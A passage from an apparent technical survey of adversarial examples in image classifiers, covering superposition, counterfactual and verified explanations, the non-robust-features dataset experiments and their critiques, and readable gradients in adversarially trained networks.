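whereas with a separate dimension for each they would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). On ordinary inputs the interference does little harm, since rare features seldom occur together and the offsets and ReLU can suppress small false readings. An attacker, however, can change all five features at once. Changing each by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the first reading by about 0.32 before the offset and ReLU, compared with 0.1 if nothing overlapped. This is the sum from the linear argument again, but now the need to save space explains where the unwanted weights come from.

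Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition accounts for.

### Gorton and Lewis's four lines of evidence

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the theoretical part of their case, they list six known facts that superposition could explain, including the existence of adversarial examples, their transfer between models, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, and the noise-like look of the perturbations. The proposed explanation for this look is that an attack on one feature works through many others that are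 related only by their overlap with the target, so the combined change has no recognisable subject. This is plausible, but the toy models process lists of numbers instead of pictures, so they cannot show whether a perturbation would look like noise. Several of the six facts also fit the linear argument.

Their second line of evidence comes from toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them on increasingly sparse data, from inputs with every feature present to inputs with one in ten present. Sparser data led to more superposition and, apart from one dip, to greater vulnerability. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Sparser data also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is.

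For the third, they reversed the experiment and trained the toy models adversarially. At a given level of sparsity, these robust models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

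The fourth line of evidence comes from a real classifier, ResNet18, trained on photographs in 1,000 classes. Its true features are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn many directions and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. More superposition should make the rebuilding less accurate. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions, they rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately than those of the ordinary model, and accuracy increased with the size of the perturbations used in training.

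This improvement may have another cause, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. A robust model might ignore fine detail, and that alone might make its activations easier to compress.

They also counted the directions in use. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features. But the single-step attack raised it only to 128, so the larger increase may be a side effect of many-step attacks.

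The main limit, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether removing it would make the network more robust. Their experiments on ResNet18 only tested how changing robustness affects an indirect measure of superposition.

### Tests and replies since then

The 2026 paper *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeated the adversarial training in toy models and again found less superposition. The robust models had dropped more of the features altogether, and this loss of information would help explain why robust models tend to be less accurate.

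Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more serious difficulty. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features in use, with the formula

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to direction i. If 100 directions are equally active, F is 100, and if one direction does nearly all the work, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

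If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce F everywhere. It did so in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. With only two classes, F as much as doubled even though the networks became more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on small colour photographs, early layers lost up to half their features and deep layers gained up to four times as many.

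These results contradict the simple rule that less superposition means more robustness, but not necessarily Gorton and Lewis's measurements, since a task with 1,000 classes might well be one of the hard tasks on which features disappear. Bereska and colleagues caution that their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so it is better suited to comparisons than to absolute counts.

Controlled experiments give the clearest support for a causal role. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained toy classifiers in which k classes had to pass through m dimensions. The correct label was always the class with the most evidence in the input, so they could recalculate it after any perturbation. The most efficient perturbation δ for turning class s into class t is proportional to

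Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W maps the input into the m dimensions and w_t and w_s are the weights that read out the two classes. Perturbations from projected gradient descent looked arbitrary but matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

The match is weak evidence by itself, because the formula holds for any linear network of this design, with or without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that an attack formula alone does not establish the cause. Stevinson and colleagues got more informative results by removing the superposition. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because every change that altered the classifier's answer also altered the correct answer. When they kept m fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

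Whether attacks transferred between models also depended on how the models arranged their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, models trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one model worked on another. Strongly correlated inputs led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers that sort photographs into ten classes. One perturbation that changed a model's answer from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. They measured how well the overlap between class weights predicted such side effects. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. The attacks behind the 0.16 figure still succeeded, so most of their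 effect must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier layers. They therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

### Adversarial changes as counterfactual explanations

Whatever its cause, an adversarial example is, taken literally, a counterfactual explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a counterfactual, they search for the input x′ with the lowest value of

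λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ the desired output, and d the distance from the original input x. The weight λ increases until the output is close enough to y′.

A targeted attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation solves almost the same problem as a search for a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and her co-authors saw the resemblance but objected that attacks usually make small changes to many variables, whereas a change to a few is more useful to people.

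In a 2022 comparison, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben identified two formal differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may well be classified correctly, as when a higher income really does make a loan safe. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, but an attacker can accept a larger change if the model still misclassifies the result.

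If static reverses the made-up classifier's decision while the left half of the image is still visibly brighter, the altered image is both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. If the decision changes because someone made the right half brighter than the left, the new decision is correct, and the image is only a counterfactual.

Changing fewer variables does not by itself make a counterfactual readable. Reversing the made-up classifier's decision with as few pixels as possible would mean choosing pixels with weights of ±0.011 and turning each black or white. This would take 210 pixels, about 2% of the image, and produce scattered dots that give no hint of left or right. Income is useful in the loan example because the applicant knows what income is, but a single pixel has no comparable meaning. Researchers who want readable counterfactual images therefore have to restrict the search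 further or change the model.

### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

Another way to explain a decision is to list the parts of the input that guarantee it. A set of features is sufficient if holding them fixed keeps the decision the same, whatever happens to the other features. A flipping set can reverse the decision if its features change while the others stay fixed. Either kind of set is minimal if every feature in it is needed.

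Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva proved in 2019 that explanations and adversarial examples determine each other through a relation called hitting set duality. That result covers explanations that hold across all inputs. In 2020, they and Nicholas Asher published a version for a single input, which is easier to follow with a small rule as an example.

Suppose that a model answers yes when

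x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)

is true, and that the input is (1, 1, 1), so that all three conditions hold.

- The minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Fixing either pair at 1 guarantees a yes.
- The minimal flipping sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Setting x₁ to 0 gives a no, and so does setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0.

Every sufficient set shares at least one member with every flipping set. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision by changing the flipping set without touching the sufficient set, despite the guarantee. Conversely, any set that shares a member with every flipping set is sufficient, because holding it fixed leaves no way to reverse the decision. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the smallest sets that include a member of each flipping set, which here means x₁ from the first and either x₂ or x₃ from the second. The same procedure recovers the flipping sets from the sufficient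 ones.

For images, the features are usually pixels, and the guarantee covers only changes of up to ε. A basic algorithm starts with every pixel in the explanation and goes through them one at a time. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove facts about networks, to check whether the decision could change if this pixel and all those already removed from the explanation varied within ε. If the verifier proves that the decision could not change, the algorithm removes the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation. For the small rule, taking the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives {x₁, x₃}, while the order x₁, x₃, x₂ gives {x₁, x₂}. Both explanations are correct, but a person who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the missing feature is irrelevant.

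Larger inputs make this much worse. If each pixel of the made-up classifier's image may vary by up to 0.02, the smallest sufficient set contains 2,273 pixels, and the smallest flipping set contains 7,223. The sufficient set is exact, but its pixels are scattered like static because the largest weights are. The number of other sets of the same size that would work equally well has more than a thousand digits. A person could not learn from any of these sets that the classifier compares the left half of the image with the right.

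In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explained how a network with about 230,000 ReLU units classified a handwritten digit, with an ε of 0.25. The standard method's explanation covered a large part of the image, and they considered it too coarse to be meaningful. It was this large partly because the verifier often ran out of time, and the standard method keeps every pixel the verifier leaves undecided.

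Their own method puts undecided pixels in a separate group and highlights those for which the verifier found a change that reverses the decision. The highlighted pixels covered only a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable change to the digit. But this network came from research on certified training, which aims to produce networks whose resistance to perturbations can be proved, so ordinary networks may not give such readable results.

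## Dataset experiments on whether adversarial changes carry information

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on whether perturbations contain non-robust features. Most later work on the question either repeats these experiments or disputes what they mean.

### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They rescale each feature so that it averages 0 over the data and its square averages 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

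average of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

In words, the feature tends to be positive for images of one class and negative for images of the other. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

average of [ the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] ≥ γ

A robust feature still points to the right class on average after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image. A useful, non-robust feature does so on the original images but not after the attack.

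Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.4 for two features. If the worst perturbation lowers the first feature's average by 0.1, to 0.3, that feature is robust. If it lowers the second feature's average by 1, to −0.6, that feature now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, because both lower the loss equally on unperturbed images.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations people choose to permit, and neither formula includes what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues worked out this dependence exactly for data from two normal distributions, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distance used to measure ε. For example, two species might differ by 10 units in one measurement and by 0.1 in another, though both measurements separate them equally well. A change of 0.1 is negligible in the first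 measurement, but in the second it moves one species' value to the other's.

### The robustified and non-robust sets

Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to filter non-robust features out of photographs, because nobody can list the features and delete those ones directly. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training photograph x as follows.

1. Record g(x), the activations in the robust model's last layer before the logits.
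2. Pick another training photograph at random as a starting image.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it is unrelated to the label. The features that predict the label should therefore be the ones the robust model uses. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a non-robust set the same way from an ordinary model. Its images look more like the random starting images than like x, so many of the labels seem wrong.

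They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test photographs. In these experiments, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ε of 0.5 allows every pixel value to change by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
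| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robustified set withstood almost half of the weaker attacks, although its training included no attacks. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the data. Networks with other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not simply encode the weights of the model that produced them.

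Training on the robustified set still gave much less protection than adversarial training. At an ε of 0.25, the network's accuracy was 77.3% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.5% on new robustified images and 48.3% on ordinary test photographs. So the network lost some protection because the images were new, and some because ordinary images differ from robustified ones.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

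Two further datasets use classic adversarial examples, in which the perturbation is the only thing that connects an image with its label.

1. Choose a target class t for each training photograph. In one dataset, t is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat has the target "deer".
2. Attack an ordinary model with projected gradient descent until it answers t, keeping the perturbation within ε.
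3. Store the perturbed photograph with the label t.

To a person, every label in the second dataset looks wrong. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on both datasets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
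| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a photograph of a cat is as likely to have the label "ship" as the label "cat", so the visible content does not help predict the label. A network that learned only from visible content would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained something the new network could learn and that also occurs in unaltered photographs of the target class.

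Fixed targets are a harder test because the visible content now predicts the wrong label perfectly. A network that learned from that content would label every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The trained network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the photographs and the target label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with a robust model, which small changes seldom affect, the figures were 5.8% for the correct label and 65.5% for the target label. This control makes it unlikely that the training procedure alone produced the 43.7% accuracy.

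These results also close a gap in the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Gabriel Goh examined which kinds of feature could meet it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition's formulas would include a mixture of a robust feature, such as a dog's snout, and a static pattern unrelated to any class, because the snout makes the mixture useful and the static makes it fragile. But an attack on such a mixture would add only the static, and a new network could learn nothing about real dogs from that.

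Non-robust features could also explain why attacks transfer between models, if different networks learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The original model's adversarial examples worked more often on the designs that learned more from these images.

### Whether readable explanations hide what a model uses

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that when explanations use regularisers or other added assumptions about what an image should look like, they hide features that the model uses. They cite *Feature Visualization* as one example. They say that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

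They did not test this on any explanation method, but it has indirect support. Fel and colleagues' prototypes got a much higher logit when the regularisation was weaker, so the regulariser was suppressing patterns that raise the logit. That alone does not show that the network uses these patterns on ordinary photographs, because they might never occur there. For adversarial perturbations, at least, the wrong-label experiments show that such patterns do occur there, since what the new networks learned from the perturbations worked on ordinary photographs.

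The claim that no explanation can be both is harder to defend. An explanation can be incomplete and still be correct about the part it covers, like the smoothed prototype of the made-up classifier. How much the omission matters depends on what the viewer wants to predict. The adversarially trained network lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features are enough to classify most of them. A viewer who knows only the readable features would also expect an ordinary network's answer to stay the same after a small change to the image, but attacks at an ε of 0.25 reduced that network's accuracy from 95.3% to 4.5%.

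### Replies in Distill

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of replies that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. Two of the replies offer other reasons why networks might learn from images with wrong labels.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports training a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled. This network too generalised to the original test set. Wallace describes the wrong-label experiments as a special case of learning from a model's errors. A model that mistakes a particular cat for a dog has probably detected something doglike, so its mistakes can show what it has learned. The result shows that wrong labels can carry information without any perturbation. It does not explain the random-target result, because there the labels were chosen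 before the attack and without regard to the image, so any information about the target class had to enter through the perturbation.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. He found that these could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. The fixed-target dataset is less open to this objection because its robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

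Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. His attack looks for an image x with a low value of

L(f₀(x), t) + L(f̃(x), y)

where L is the loss, f₀ the network under attack, t the target class and y the original class. The last network in the formula, f̃, is the average of several others trained in the same way. The attack therefore has to change the answer of one network while leaving the answer of the others alone, so it cannot use patterns they have in common.

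Nakkiran's result shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that vulnerability may have other causes, which could include the interference that the superposition hypothesis describes. It remained unclear how often ordinary attacks produce examples like Nakkiran's, since he had designed his attack specifically to avoid shared patterns.

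### Usefulness beyond supervised classification

A pattern can help a classifier without carrying any information about the object itself. If someone stamped a small square on every training photograph of a cat, a network would learn to recognise cats by the square. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suspected that non-robust features are shortcuts of this sort. They thought a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning.

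Li and colleagues rebuilt robust and non-robust datasets with Ilyas and colleagues' method and used them to train networks in three ways that need no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. To compare the methods, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

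On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.79 with every method, whereas the non-robust set fell to 0.43 with contrastive learning and 0.31 with its worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust set scored 0.65 with supervised learning but only 0.14 with diffusion. Attacks similarly transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when those networks had the same design.

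These results narrow the meaning of "useful" but do not contradict the definition, which only requires a feature to predict the label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. Most of what the network can learn from a non-robust image is the leftover content of the random starting image. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and these did not carry over to other methods either, so supervised learning is less likely to be a special case.

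They also questioned the robustified set. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, a supervised network trained on it was 18.9% accurate at an ε of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured. But with contrastive learning, robustness almost disappeared, and accuracy was 0.23% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

### Non-robust features tied to visible patterns

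Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether non-robust features are related to the things people recognise. These features could be separate quirks of the dataset, or they could be small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which a small perturbation can alter without changing the dog's overall shape.

Springer and colleagues combined Ilyas and colleagues' two methods to test whether robust and non-robust features are related. They trained networks on wrong-label images, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified photographs, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained with random targets should do no better than chance, and one trained with fixed targets should do worse than chance.

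Both networks did better than chance. On CIFAR-10 photographs that Springer and colleagues had robustified to various degrees, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% and the fixed-target network scored 11% to 14%, where chance is 10%. On nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%, the random-target network scored 24% to 31% and the fixed-target network scored 22% to 24%. The fixed-target results are more convincing because leaked robust features should lower them, but on CIFAR-10 they are only slightly above chance.

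If non-robust features are often parts of meaningful patterns, a prototype that shows the whole pattern gives a viewer at least a rough idea of what the network responds to. It would still not show which part matters. For example, if the network responds to a dog's nose, a viewer can easily overlook the nose in a picture of the whole dog.

Another of their measurements suggests that non-robust features vary more from network to network than robust ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test photographs rebuilt from another ordinary network's activations, and 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's activations.

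### Separating bugs from features

After these objections, there were two kinds of adversarial example and no way to tell which kind an attack had produced. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure to distinguish them. They call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" when they do not depend on adding or removing features of the data.

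Their measure relies on the observation that networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, usually learn similar decision boundaries. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should therefore affect all of them, while a bug should affect only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues trained four such networks for each attacked network and averaged their output probabilities. They then calculated

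JS_Δ = (distance between the averaged outputs for the original and the attacked image) / (average distance for pairs of ordinary photographs from the same two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The division corrects for confident networks, which produce larger distances for any pair of images. If ordinary cats and deer are 0.8 apart, an attack that moves the averaged output by 0.04 scores 0.05 and is probably a bug. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' averaged output about as much as replacing a cat with a deer would.

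Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiments on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they used Nakkiran's attack, which produces low scores by design, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%. The perturbations that did not change other networks' answers therefore also taught a new network almost nothing.

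The second check uses augmentation, which means the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that many developers apply to photographs during training. A network trained this way should learn features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to adversarial images after the attack.

| Attack | Keeps the target label after augmentation | Returns to the original label |
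|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient descent | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's non-transferable attack | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The ordinary attacks survived slight shifts of the image about as well as a real feature should. Most of the non-transferable attacks stopped working, although 98.1% had reached their target before the shift. Random shifts also reduce static in generated prototypes, and these figures suggest that they mainly remove bugs. They may do much less to remove non-robust features, which can survive them.

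Crawford and colleagues then measured how common bugs are among successful attacks on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the share of these attacks with a JS_Δ below 0.10. As before, ε limits the change to each pixel value. A dash marks sizes for which they give no figure.

| ε | Ordinary network | Network trained on robustified data | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
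| 3/255 | 39.6% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Only the weakest attacks on an ordinary network mainly exploit bugs. Changing a feature of the data usually takes a larger perturbation, but gradient-based attacks mostly change features once they are allowed perturbations that large. Adversarial training increases the perturbation size needed both to exploit bugs and to change features.

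Bugs also seem to have a separate cause. The loss around them has a sharp minimum, so a small random change to the image undoes the attack. Around feature-based examples, the loss is about as flat as it is around natural photographs. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at an ε of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But this training did not make the features more robust. The average perturbation needed to change them, measured over the whole image, stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

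The measure also helped explain the weakness of robustified data. Against attacks with an ε of 8/255, a network trained on such data had an accuracy of 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. If the data contained only robust features, the successful attacks should have been bugs, but more than 90% of them scored above the cutoff. Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on robustified data to rebuild the photographs a second time. The results looked like their random starting images, as in the non-robust set, rather than the classes they were supposed to show.

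They conclude that robustified data still contain non-robust features, because robust features are partly made of them. A network trained in the ordinary way can pick out these non-robust parts and ignore the rest. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' idea of entanglement but weakens their experiment, because their test photographs may also have contained non-robust features that a network could have recognised directly.

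Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuum, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a score just above 0.10 is weak evidence that an attack changed a feature. A real feature that networks learn in only some training runs would look like a bug. Conversely, all five networks have the same design and training method, so a quirk that these always produce would look like a feature of the data.

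### Signal, noise or artefact

The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already described quirks of this kind in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He objects that the debate allows for only two options, random noise and real signal, and adds a third, the artefact. An artefact is a pattern that the processing method produces but that is still useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to a lamp's position and brightness, even though its shape comes largely from the lens and nobody in the room would see it.

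Non-robust features could be artefacts in this sense. They predict well on new photographs, so they are not random noise, but they could still result from a reliable interaction between the photographs and the network's design. But a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people, and Buckner considers these contrasts real.

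The riddle in his title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why finding green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green. The same emeralds also fit the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. One common answer, from W. V. Quine, is that evolution has given people a sense of which similarities to rely on. A network has no such evolutionary history, and if its unfamiliar features predict well, it is not obvious that scientists should prefer the features people use. Buckner suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold may already depend on such unfamiliar patterns.

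He proposes several ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in image generators' output. They could also vary the method and see which features keep appearing. The dataset experiments already do some of this. Non-robust features persist when the random start or the network design changes, but Li and colleagues found that they lose most of their usefulness when the learning method changes.

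Buckner's other test is whether changing a feature changes anything else. For example, removing a lens flare does not move the lamp. This test is hard to apply to photographs, because editing the static or the fur in a picture never changes the animal that was photographed.

An artefact matters as much as a real feature to someone explaining a network, because the network's answer depends on it either way. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to remove the artefact or feature. Engineers could reduce the checkerboard patterns by changing the operation that caused them, without losing anything useful. But if a non-robust feature is a real property of cats that people don't see, a network that stops using it may recognise fewer cats.

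## Image experiments that make adversarial changes readable

An ordinary network responds to faint patterns that people cannot interpret, so a search that follows its gradients usually produces changes that look like noise. Researchers have obtained readable changes either by training the network differently or by keeping the search close to realistic images. Both approaches add something that was not in the original network, which makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from that network.

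### Large attacks on robust models

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used projected gradient descent to attack ordinary and robust networks, allowing much larger changes to the images than usual. Attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like members of another class, while attacks on ordinary networks with the same method and size limit (ε) produced noisy versions of the original photographs. The larger limit alone therefore cannot explain why the images became readable.

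Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the attack into a way of generating prototypes. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet and searched for

x = the x′ with the lowest L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, y the target class and x₀ the starting image. If x₀ is a photograph of something else, this is a targeted attack. If x₀ is a random seed, the result is a generated prototype. Sixty steps were enough for recognisable images, without any regulariser.

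The next table compares the budgets in the two studies. These budgets limit the change to the image as a whole, as Ilyas and colleagues' did. Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks with per-pixel budgets and obtained similar images.

| Dataset | ε in training | ε of the readable attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | Tsipras and colleagues |
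| ImageNet, 9 broad classes | 1 | 40 | Tsipras and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 3 | 40 | Santurkar and colleagues |

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ε of 3 allows a typical change of about 0.008 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ε of 40 allows about 0.10. Tsipras and colleagues say that training against the larger values of ε would be impossible, because they allow changes big enough to turn an image into a real member of another class.

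Santurkar and colleagues drew the seeds from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the target class. This helped the search somewhat, because each seed already had roughly the right colours and layout. But the search also worked without this help, when it started from photographs of other classes. For that experiment they used an ε of 300, which hardly restricts the search.

Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet prototypes scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher for varied images that another classifier labels confidently. BigGAN, a network built to generate images, scored 233. On a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the prototypes scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their prototypes being essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers. A prototype may therefore look unnatural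 even when other classifiers recognise it, as they recognised most of Fel and colleagues' MACO images.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to maximise single activations in the last layer before the logits. In an ordinary network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. In a robust network, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable feature whether the search started from noise or a photograph. The feature also appeared in the test photographs where that activation was highest, so it was not an artefact of the search.

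Engstrom and colleagues used no regulariser in their search. They argue that the resulting pictures therefore depend only on the network, which avoids the usual doubt about what a regulariser added.

Santurkar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, then used the search to turn one animal into the other. This worked when training used a whole-image budget. With a per-pixel budget, the zebras did not turn into plausible horses, and the network seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, much as the hypothetical goldfish detector had learned to recognise water. This failure supports using the images as explanations, because a method that simply drew attractive horses would have hidden the problem. The blue-sky reading is an interpretation of the pictures, however, so testing the network on horses without sky behind them would be a useful check.

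### Why robust gradients are readable

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small perturbations that people do not notice. Changing a robust network's answer therefore usually takes a visible change. This explains why the change has to be large, but not why it looks like a dog instead of very strong static.

Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) treats that part as a thin, curved surface called a manifold. A small change along the surface gives another natural image, perhaps of an animal with darker fur, while a change that leaves the surface adds something natural images lack, such as static.

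The gradient g at an image has one part that points along the surface and another, g_off, that points away from it. A small change u alters the output by about g · u. If u is random noise of strength σ in every direction, the average squared effects are

σ²‖g‖² for all the noise, and σ²‖g_off‖² for the part that leaves the surface.

The ratio ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² is therefore both the share of the network's noise sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise and the share of the gradient that points off the surface. If that share is small, which Srinivas and colleagues call off-manifold robustness, the gradient must lie mostly along the surface. Their proof covers very small noise.

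The made-up classifier that compares the two halves of an image illustrates this. Suppose natural images differ only in the brightness of their halves. The static in the classifier's weights is ten times as strong as the half-and-half pattern, so the ratio is 99%. If training reduced the static to a tenth of the pattern's strength, the ratio would drop to 1%, and the gradient would show two plain halves.

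Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but it removes mainly the off-surface part. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to classify natural images, and can lose the rest with little harm to its classification. They confirmed off-manifold robustness in networks trained with projected gradient descent and with two other methods. This robustness correlated well with how closely a network's gradients resembled those of an image generator, which is their measure of how natural a gradient looks. The measure involves no human judgements.

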